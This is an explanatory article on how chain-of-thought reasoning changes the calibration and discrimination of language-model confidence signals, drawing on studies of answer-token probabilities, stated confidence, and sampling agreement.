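# How extended chain-of-thought reasoning changes what a language model's confidence signals tell us

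## What are the confidence channels of a reasoning model, and how are they scored?

A language model's confidence is an estimate, based on the model's own outputs, of the probability that its answer is correct. A program can use this estimate to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a human expert. Researchers developed most methods for measuring confidence on models that answered immediately. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning first, and that reasoning affects every quantity that could be used to measure their confidence.

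### The trace and the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The final answer is the last stretch of tokens this loop produces, and its probabilities depend on everything written before it.

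A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The studies use two ways to get one. The older way is to prompt an ordinary chat model to work step by step. The newer way is to train a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought (its trace) without being asked, usually between special markers that separate it from the answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, stress that traces differ from chat models' chains of thought in more than length. Traces also contain backtracking, checks and alternative approaches, along with phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" that chat models rarely produce.

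The experiments use "without reasoning" in more than one sense. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that take images as well as text. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, then compared the unprompted version with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning-trained variant of the same base model. Their baseline is the unprompted model, which writes no chain. Yoon and colleagues gave chat models and reasoning models the same step-by-step instructions, so their baseline writes a chain, though a plainer one. One of their pairs is a single model, Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode on or off, so differences in weights can't explain the results for that pair. A gain over a baseline that writes a plain chain is little evidence of how a reasoning model would compare with one that writes no chain.

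### Three places to read confidence

Take the question "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?" Suppose a reasoning model writes a trace that recalls Jupiter's rotation of just under ten hours, considers Saturn at about ten and a half, and settles on Jupiter. It then writes "Jupiter" as its answer and adds "Confidence: 85%". (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The **answer-token probability** is the probability the model gave to "Jupiter" at the point where it wrote the answer, say 0.99. For an answer of several tokens, the usual method is to multiply:

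$$P(y \mid x, r) = \prod_{l} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, r)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ the trace and $y_l$ the $l$-th token of the answer. Token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 multiply to 0.72, so long answers score lower simply because they are long. Welch and colleagues therefore also report perplexity, which uses the average log probability per token. They compute all these scores over the answer tokens only, excluding the trace.

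The 85% is the **stated confidence**, which papers often call verbalized confidence. Its format varies. Yoon and colleagues had models choose one of ten bins, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question and rescaled the numbers to sum to 1. In any format, the model generates the number as ordinary text, and nothing in that process requires it to match the 0.99.

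**Agreement** is the share of repeated runs that match the majority answer. The model answers the same question several times, writing a new trace each time. If seven of ten runs end in Jupiter and three in Saturn, agreement is 0.7. Welch and colleagues compute it this way, with ten runs, and call it "consistency".

In a model that answers at once, agreement and answer-token probability are nearly the same quantity: draw often enough from a distribution that gives Jupiter 0.7 and about 70% of the draws will be Jupiter. A trace pulls them apart. The share of runs that end in answer $a$ now estimates an average over all the traces the model might have written,

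$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

while the answer-token probability is $P(a \mid x, r)$ for the one trace it did write. A model can give its answer 0.99 in every one of ten runs and still split seven to three.

Some researchers use a hybrid method in which they show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of the token "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Welch and colleagues call this "self-reported confidence", which causes confusion because the model never writes a number. The score is a token probability for a second question, so results for it do not transfer to stated confidence as defined above.

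### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers, so about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model's scores can be perfect on one measure and poor on the other.

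A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right could give every answer a confidence of 0.60, or it could give each right answer 0.99 and each wrong answer 0.90.

| | Every answer 0.60 | Right 0.99, wrong 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.600 | 0.954 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0.354 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.354 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
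| PRR (higher is better) | 0 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The flat 0.60 gets a perfect score even though it is useless for picking out errors. ECE also depends on where the bins fall. The 0.354 in the table assumes that 0.90 and 0.99 share a bin, and it becomes 0.366 if they are in separate bins. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues also report mean confidence minus accuracy. Across all their question sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%.

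AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. With a flat 0.60, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. In the second case, the right answer has higher confidence in every pair, so the AUROC is 1.

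The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) also scores the ranking, based on how many errors are avoided by rejecting the least confident answers first. If 40 of the 100 answers are wrong, rejecting 40 at random leaves about 24 errors among the remaining 60. A perfect ranking gives the 40 wrong answers the lowest confidence, so rejecting 40 leaves no errors. PRR is the ranking's improvement over random rejection, across all possible cut-offs, divided by the improvement of a perfect ranking. A ranking worse than random gets a negative score.

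The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It responds to both properties. In the table, it is worse for the model with the perfect ranking, because that model's 40 wrong answers at 0.90 confidence each have a squared difference of 0.81.

If a trace moved a model from the first column to the second, one researcher could report that reasoning had ruined its confidence and another that reasoning had perfected it, and both would have measured correctly. The first column's problem is more serious, because rescaling can't recover an order that the scores never had. Someone with a set of questions whose answers are known can repair the second column by reading 0.99 as "right" and 0.90 as "wrong". Rescaling that keeps the order of the scores doesn't change AUROC or PRR.

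Reasoning also usually raises accuracy, which can change ECE even when the model expresses confidence in the same way. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time. To guard against this, Yoon and colleagues use two sets of trivia-style questions, on which a chain of thought does little to improve accuracy. Welch and colleagues rely mainly on PRR, which is largely insensitive to accuracy.

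### The starting point in 2023

The case for asking a model how sure it is goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which tested chat models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method rewards responses people prefer and tends to make token probabilities less well calibrated. On three question-answering datasets, the models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, frequently with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

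For GPT-3.5-turbo on the trivia set TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.140 for the model's probabilities to 0.068 for a stated number. On the science questions of SciQ, asking for a single number helped little (0.256 to 0.234), but asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduced ECE to 0.132 with two guesses and 0.065 with four. Claude 1 did worse on SciQ with a single stated number than with its probabilities. The improvement was mostly in calibration. Ranking, measured by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, rose from 0.869 to 0.879 for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA and fell slightly for GPT-4, from 0.950 to 0.937.

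Two details limit how far the finding applies to reasoning models. First, many of the models were closed and gave no token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from how often ten sampled answers agreed. This was a fair substitute for models that answered at once, but it would not be after a reasoning trace. Second, they tried a chain-of-thought prompt before the answer and concluded that it did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. Whether a trained reasoning trace does better is a separate question, and there is much more later evidence on it.

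### What an outsider can read

Stated confidence is available from any model that can follow an instruction, and it takes only a few extra tokens. Agreement is nearly as widely available, but each run requires a full reasoning trace. The user may also have little control over how random the runs are. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide, for example, says that the temperature setting, which controls that randomness, has no effect when the model reasons.

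Access to answer-token probabilities depends on the provider, whose API (the interface through which programs call a model) may return them as log probabilities, or "logprobs". Michael and colleagues planned to compare logprobs with stated confidence for their eleven models, five of them reasoning models. They could get no logprobs from OpenAI's o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek, and in the end they made the comparison only for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all of them chat models.

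OpenAI does not provide log probabilities when its recent models reason. In a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message for some GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Others in the thread did get log probabilities from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, with reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, likewise instructs developers to remove the logprobs parameters unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but they then produce no reasoning trace, so the log probabilities can't show how a trace affects the answer. Where log probabilities are available, they cover only the tokens of the visible message, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*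 reference.

Google had promoted log probabilities for its Gemini models in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a post for developers on its Vertex AI cloud platform. In 2026, users reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now failed. When a forum user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, the answer on Google's forum was that the system was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities.

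DeepSeek, by contrast, has expanded access to log probabilities since Michael and colleagues ran their study. Its current reference page, *Chat Completions API*, lists separate fields for the log probabilities of answer tokens and trace tokens. A token outside the 20 most likely at its position gets a placeholder value of −9999. This rarely matters for the answer the model gave, but it limits the study of answers it did not give.

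A researcher who wants the answer-token probability after a trace usually has to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Welch and colleagues worked with Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, while Michael and colleagues could test stated confidence on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When results for the two channels seem to conflict, they often come from models of quite different size and strength.

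## Why does the probability of the final answer approach 1 after a reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace usually states the answer before the model begins its final answer, often in a sentence such as "so the answer is Jupiter". Producing the final answer is then close to copying, and a language model assigns a probability close to 1 to a token it can copy from nearby text. If the trace had ended with Saturn instead, the probability of "Saturn" would have been about as high.

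The shift appears even in models without special reasoning training. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without intermediate steps on six pretrained Llama and Gemma models from 2024. With the steps, the probabilities of the closing phrase "answer is ..." were higher and more tightly clustered. Entropy was also lower on three datasets with a fixed list of possible answers. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it is 0 when one token has all the probability. Some of this may reflect format, because the phrase includes the words "answer" and "is". Yang and colleagues also argue that a chain of thought works partly by getting the model to follow an answer template.

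In reasoning models, the probability of the final answer rises gradually. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) stops a trace at successive points, inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and measures the entropy of the next token. The entropy starts high, declines as the trace goes on, and levels off about when accuracy stops improving. So part of the rise in probability accompanies real progress on the question. Another part comes from how sampling works and would occur even if the trace made no progress.

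### One trace out of many

The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $x$, averaged over every reasoning trace $r$ it might write, is $P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$. The answer token's probability after a single run is only the last factor, for the trace that was sampled. It doesn't measure how likely that trace was or which answers other traces would have led to.

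Take an invented multiple-choice question on which 60% of the model's traces end in A, 30% in B and 10% in C. After any trace, the model gives that trace's conclusion 0.99 and the other two answers 0.005 each. The overall probability of A is then

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.005 + 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.596$$

and the same sum gives 0.3005 for B and 0.1035 for C. Yet the reading for the trace's own conclusion is 0.99 in every run.

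How wrong is 0.99? That depends on how often each answer is right. Suppose the truth follows the same split, so that over many questions like this one A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the trace that the model happens to write has no bearing on which answer is right. One run on each of 100 such questions would give, on average:

| Trace ends in | Runs | Answer-token probability | Right answers |
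|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.99 | 36 |
| B | 30 | 0.99 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 0.99 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 0.99 | 46 |

A single sampled answer is right 46% of the time, but its confidence is 0.99. A user with a set of solved questions could correct the average confidence by reading 0.99 as 0.46. Adjusting the score cannot recover which answers are more likely to be right, because answers of A and C have the same score even though A is six times as likely to be right.

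A trace can raise confidence so much without adding any information because the reader waits until the trace is finished and then looks up the probability of the answer it ended in. On average, a trace doesn't raise the probability of an answer chosen in advance. The average reading for A over all traces, including those that end in B or C, is 0.596, exactly what it was before the model wrote anything.

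The same result appears in the entropy of the distribution over the three answers, which is 1.30 bits before the model writes anything and 0.09 bits after any trace. The other 1.21 bits, 93% of the total, are uncertainty about which trace the model will write, and sampling the trace removes it. In this example, the choice of trace is random and carries no information about which answer is correct. Real traces usually carry some, because a calculation without mistakes is evidence for its result, and to that extent the higher probability is justified.

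Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the places in a text where such draws happen. Earlier work, they argued, had measured uncertainty at the final tokens, which are nearly certain once everything before them is fixed. They took one response from GPT-3.5, went back to each token in turn, substituted other tokens that the model might well have chosen there, and had it finish the text many times from each. This gives a distribution over final answers at every position $t$:

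$$o_t(a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid x, r_{<t})\, P(a \mid x, r_{<t}, w)$$

Here $w$ runs over the possible tokens at that position, and $r_{<t}$ is the text before it. At the first token, $o_t$ equals $P(a \mid x)$, the average of $P(a \mid x, r)$ over all traces, and by the end of the trace it has moved to that trace's own $P(a \mid x, r)$, which is the probability of the answer token.

One of their illustrations is the question "Who is the current British head of state?" A chain that puts the current year at 2021 leads to Queen Elizabeth, and one that puts it at 2024 leads to King Charles. In a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until the 34th token, where the distribution suddenly collapsed onto Mia Sara, a wrong answer. *Forking Fast* (2026), which presents a cheaper way to estimate these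 distributions, describes the same general pattern, in which $o_t$ stays flat or drifts slowly for long stretches and changes abruptly between them, sometimes at a single token. The final answer token comes after these changes, so its probability doesn't show how close the text came to reaching a different answer.

### A sound forecast of the next token

The 0.99 in the example is correct as a forecast of the next token. Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token of existing text. When a page of argument for C in such text ends with "therefore the answer must be", the next token is nearly always C, even if the argument is bad. If a user reran only the last step of the example with the same trace, the model would write the same answer about 99 times in 100.

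For a model that answers immediately, this forecast can also serve as an estimate of correctness. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that models with only pretraining are typically well calibrated for the next token, and that the whole response to a multiple-choice question can be a single token. The probabilities these models give to A, B, C and D are therefore often calibrated estimates of whether each answer is correct. After a reasoning trace, the next-token forecast no longer serves as such an estimate, because the model has already chosen its answer in the preceding text.

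Using the full sum $P(a \mid x)$ does not reliably restore the link. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this sum on four datasets with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Only pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Calibration broke down when the models wrote a chain of thought first, and also after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning.

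Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model gives its most common answer in 70% of its responses, on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from that answer, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. But the model can do this only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing, and with a chain of thought, the answer depends on steps it hasn't yet taken. The worked example's assumption that each answer is correct as often as the traces reach it was therefore too optimistic.

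Uncertainty does not always appear as variation between traces, either. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 responses per training question, with Qwen3-8B as their default model, to set target confidences for the model. Of these targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, because many questions had only right responses or only wrong ones. When the model always gets a question wrong, sampling more traces can reveal the problem only if the wrong answers differ. If every trace reaches the same wrong answer, $P(a \mid x)$ is close to 1 for that answer, and the error can't be detected from the sampling distribution.

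Some uncertainty can still remain at the last token. If a trace ends with "it is either Jupiter or Saturn", the answer token might get a probability of 0.6. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) report a milder case in *Multiple Choice Questions*, which tested seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. One model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave it a probability of 0.94, compared with more than 0.99 after correct reasoning. If wrong answers consistently got lower probabilities than correct ones, a gap between 0.94 and 0.99 would be as useful for ranking answers as one between 0.2 and 0.9, but a single hand-picked case can't establish that pattern.

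The copying account doesn't fit another case from Fu and colleagues. The model had to pick which of four conditions is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its chain of thought described all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), but the model still picked bradycardia, which was correct. The probability of that answer was about ten percentage points higher than when the model answered directly. The chain contained no reason to choose bradycardia, so something other than a conclusion reached in the chain must have raised the probability.

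### Testing implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues gave the copying account a name, implicit answer conditioning, and tested it on vision-language models. They define the rise in confidence as

$$\Delta s = s(\hat{y} \mid x, r) - s(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer the model gave and $s$ is a score from its answer tokens. The second term is the score when the model has to answer with no chain, which is a different quantity from the average over traces. If the rise comes from the trace having settled on an answer, it should be about the same size for right and wrong answers.

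On the visual mathematics questions of MathVista, they cut off Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's reasoning chains at successive points and measured the probability of the answer the model would eventually give. That probability rose in nearly the same way for right and wrong answers. In one example, the correct measurement was 2 inches, but the probability of "3 inches" climbed steeply as the chain converged on it. Fu and colleagues tested other models on text questions and found a larger rise for wrong answers than for right ones. The two results are compatible if the probability of right answers starts closer to 1 and has less room to rise.

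If every score rose by the same amount, their order wouldn't change. The ranking could get worse if the rise varied between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, or if the scores ended up so close to 1 that small random differences decided their order. Welch and colleagues found that rankings based on answer tokens generally got worse with reasoning, so at least one of these probably happens.

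Welch and colleagues found that a higher number of reasoning tokens correlated with lower confidence on every measure, controlling for whether the answer was right. This counts against the length of the chain as the main reason the probability approaches 1. But the correlation is across different questions, and hard questions tend to produce both long chains and low confidence, so it doesn't tell us how a longer chain would affect confidence on the same question.

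By contrast, on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct gave its answer a higher probability the more often the chain had mentioned it, even among wrong answers alone. The correlation was positive for answer-token measures across all the datasets and chat models tested with a chain-of-thought prompt, but near zero for agreement between runs. This correlation doesn't establish a cause either, because a model may repeat an answer more often on questions where the answer's probability would have been high anyway.

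The masking experiment addresses this objection by changing the chain. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which the chain of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct named the predicted answer. They replaced every exact occurrence of that answer in the chain with a placeholder and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. They did the same on MathVista. The table gives the PRR, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

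| Dataset and score | No chain | Chain | Chain, answer masked | Chain, random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| OK-VQA, perplexity | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.436 | 0.146 |
| OK-VQA, mean token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |
| MathVista, sequence probability | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| MathVista, perplexity | 0.513 | 0.100 | 0.184 | −0.050 |
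| MathVista, mean token entropy | 0.526 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.010 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the chain recovers 94% of the ranking quality that the sequence probability had lost, while random masking recovers 19%. The final answers are identical in all three conditions with a chain, so a change in accuracy can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that the answer's presence in the chain causes the loss.

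The MathVista result is harder to interpret. Masking the answer recovers only 21% of the loss for the sequence probability, which looks like a much weaker effect, but masking may also remove steps that a mathematical argument needs. That is probably why random masking makes the ranking worse on MathVista, and masking the answer may have some of the same effect. The number given as the final answer may also appear earlier in the working. The gain over random masking is fairly similar on the two datasets, at 0.232 on MathVista and 0.265 on OK-VQA. Random masking is a debatable baseline, though, because the two procedures remove different kinds of token.

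Explicit mentions are also only a proxy for what the hypothesis describes, because a chain can leave no doubt about its conclusion without naming it. Welch and colleagues take the remaining gap between 0.475 and 0.498 as a sign of this. They report how masking changed the ranking but not how far it lowered the probabilities, which would have been the more direct test. The chains were also short, averaging 49 tokens for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on OK-VQA. The traces of its reasoning-trained counterpart, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged 295 tokens on the same dataset and 1,373 on MathVista. Masking might affect a long trace quite differently if the trace considers several answers and rejects most of them.

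In a more extreme test, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reason and answer several times in a row on each of 200 MathVista questions, with all the earlier text still in view. The log probability of the answer was clearly below zero in the first round but almost exactly zero from the second round on, which means a probability of almost 1. They say the model did not become more accurate from round to round.

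Michael and colleagues encountered the same problem in a preregistered comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence. Their prompts asked for the reasoning first, limited to 100 words on the multiple-choice sets, and then for the answer. They noticed that a phrase like "therefore the answer should be: C" in the reasoning biased the probability of the answer token that followed. They published the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 anyway, with a warning. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. The calibration errors were close, though often slightly lower for stated confidence.

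Stated confidence also comes after the reasoning. Wang and colleagues write the probability of stating the number $c$ as $\pi_\theta(c \mid x, r, a)$, given the question $x$, the trace $r$ and the answer $a$. So coming after a trace isn't enough to make a signal useless. The answer token is the conclusion of an argument that is already complete, while the stated number is a judgement about that conclusion. A trace full of doubts can therefore lead to a low number even when only one answer could follow.

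### Training that lowers entropy

Reasoning models also differ from prompted chat models in their training, and this may be a second cause. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to a question and a program checks the final answers. The widely used algorithm GRPO then gives each response an advantage, its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

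If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a wrong answer gets the same reward whether its token had a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

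Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in reinforcement learning unless they took steps to prevent it. Performance $R$ closely followed the entropy $H$ as $R = -a e^{H} + b$, which implies a ceiling of $-a + b$ when entropy reaches zero. They attribute the drop to which tokens the training favours. Making an already likely token more probable concentrates the distribution, while making a rare one more probable spreads it out. In their runs, training mostly favoured likely tokens, so entropy kept falling. A follow-up, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), reports the same imbalance at the token level in GRPO and similar algorithms, where tokens that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it.

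*Recipe* (2025), a summary of work by Cui and colleagues in the documentation of the training library verl, names overconfidence as a consequence of falling entropy, but its results cover only entropy and accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. After GRPO training on mathematics problems, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. Jin and colleagues then varied the entropy directly by adding a term to the training objective. Lowering entropy made the overconfidence worse. Raising entropy reduced the overconfidence, with a larger reduction at the stronger of two settings.

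That ordering suggests a causal link, though in only one model. It is also based on the average log probability per token over the whole response. Nearly all the tokens in a long response belong to the reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the answer token.

Training could change either factor in the sum over traces. It could push $P(a \mid x, r)$ even closer to 1 after a given trace, or it could narrow $P(r \mid x)$, so that the model writes fewer kinds of trace. Suppose training changes the earlier example so that 78% of traces end in A, 20% in B and 2% in C, while the truth still splits 60/30/10. A single run is now right 53% of the time, up from 46%, which is the kind of improvement the training is meant to produce. The answer token's probability after a trace is still 0.99, but the overall probability of A has risen from 0.60 to 0.77, even though A is still right only 60% of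 the time.

Researchers can't tell from the entropy they usually log during training whether a model has dropped its errors or lost some of its correct ways to solve a problem. Either change could lower this entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average token entropy mixes successful attempts with failed ones and reasoning tokens with formatting tokens, and that it is not the entropy of the distribution over complete traces.

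The training can't be the whole explanation. Welch and colleagues ran the same chat model, with identical weights, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, and its answer-token probabilities were higher with the prompt. Training may add to the effect, since Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking generally lost more ranking quality than the prompted chat model. But its traces on MathVista were also about eight times as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer traces.

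## How much does the answer-token probability still say about correctness?

After a reasoning trace, the model assigns most of its answers a probability close to 1. How useful these probabilities are depends on how far they exceed the model's actual accuracy, and on whether correct answers still tend to get slightly higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

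Fu and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on the more than 15,000 MMLU questions, using two prompts. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning and then the letter. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen letter rose in every model, and it rose more when the letter was wrong. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), first on all questions and then on those where a model chose the same letter under both prompts.

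| Model | All, direct | All, reasoning | Same letter, direct | Same letter, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

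Across all questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in five models and fell slightly in the two from OpenAI. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model, so the improvement isn't evidence of more cautious probabilities.

Looking only at the same-letter questions removes this effect. A model gives the same answers to them under both prompts, so its accuracy is the same and any change in ECE must come from the probabilities. ECE rose in all seven models, including GPT-4o. If the models had been underconfident when they answered directly, higher probabilities would have lowered ECE. The rise ranged from 0.02 in three of the models to 0.15 in the two Llamas. These questions are probably easier than the rest, since an answer that stays the same under both prompts is more likely to be right.

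Answer-token probability rose in nearly all 57 subjects. In history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, yet the probability assigned to wrong answers still rose considerably.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured how well the answer-token probability ranks correct answers above wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. They computed the probability's AUROC on three multiple-choice datasets, comparing direct answers with step-by-step answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (2025), a reasoning model whose reasoning they could switch off.

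| Model | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.68 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

The answer-token probability became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in all six comparisons, but its AUROC stayed well above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. For the reasoning model on MMLU, the entropy over the answer options fell by 87%, while AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.64. Cheng and colleagues also report 92% accuracy on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B with a chain of thought, which is surprisingly high for a model of that size, so the direction of their results probably deserves more trust than the exact numbers.

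Part of the decline may come from a change in which questions the model gets wrong. The reasoning model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% to 77%. If reasoning mostly fixed mistakes that already had low probabilities, the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot even if no probabilities had changed.

Token probabilities are also a poor way to compare models. After reasoning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had lower entropy and lower accuracy than Llama-3.1-8B on all three sets.

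The evidence is less clear for open-ended questions and news summaries. Cheng and colleagues tested three styles of reasoning prompt on four models and four datasets. The AUROC of perplexity fell in 41 of the 48 settings when they judged correctness by matching text, but in only 23 when they judged it by meaning. Their perplexity formula also covers a whole token sequence without separating the answer from the chain of thought before it, so these counts are weak evidence about the answer tokens.

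Welch and colleagues found much larger losses in vision-language models. The table compares two models released in 2025: Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, when answering directly, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The task in Oxford-IIIT Pet is to identify the breed of a cat or dog, and MMMU-Pro-Vision is a set of expert-level questions presented entirely as images.

| Dataset | Accuracy | PRR, sequence probability | PRR, mean token entropy | ECE, sequence probability |
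|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 77.2% | 0.710 → 0.120 | 0.735 → 0.086 | 0.061 → 0.228 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 56.0% | 0.525 → 0.110 | 0.510 → 0.065 | 0.199 → 0.341 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 56.6% | 0.450 → 0.357 | 0.479 → 0.403 | 0.485 → 0.433 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 80.3% | 0.432 → 0.011 | 0.413 → −0.056 | 0.214 → 0.189 |

After reasoning, ranking answers by answer-token probability separates correct from incorrect ones no better than chance on MathVista, and only slightly better on the pet photographs and OK-VQA. Accuracy hardly changed on the latter two, so a shift towards harder errors is unlikely to explain the weaker ranking there. The decline is consistent with implicit answer conditioning.

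Some of the figures in the ECE column are misleadingly reassuring. On MathVista, ECE improved from 0.214 to 0.189 even though the sequence probability no longer ranked correct answers above wrong ones. A model that gave every answer a probability of exactly 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate. The Thinking model's ECE and error rate were 0.228 and 22.8% on the pets, 0.433 and 43.4% on MMMU-Pro-Vision, and 0.189 and 19.7% on MathVista. Its sequence probability was nearly constant at 1 on these three datasets, and its ECE fell on two of them because it made fewer mistakes.

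MMMU-Pro-Vision is unusual because its PRR is still 0.357 even though the ECE and accuracy imply a mean probability of about 0.999, as extreme as on the pet photographs. Tiny differences just below 1 helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones on this benchmark, but not on MathVista. Fu and colleagues' single example, with a probability of 0.94 for a wrong answer and more than 0.99 after correct reasoning, would be a mild instance of the same pattern.

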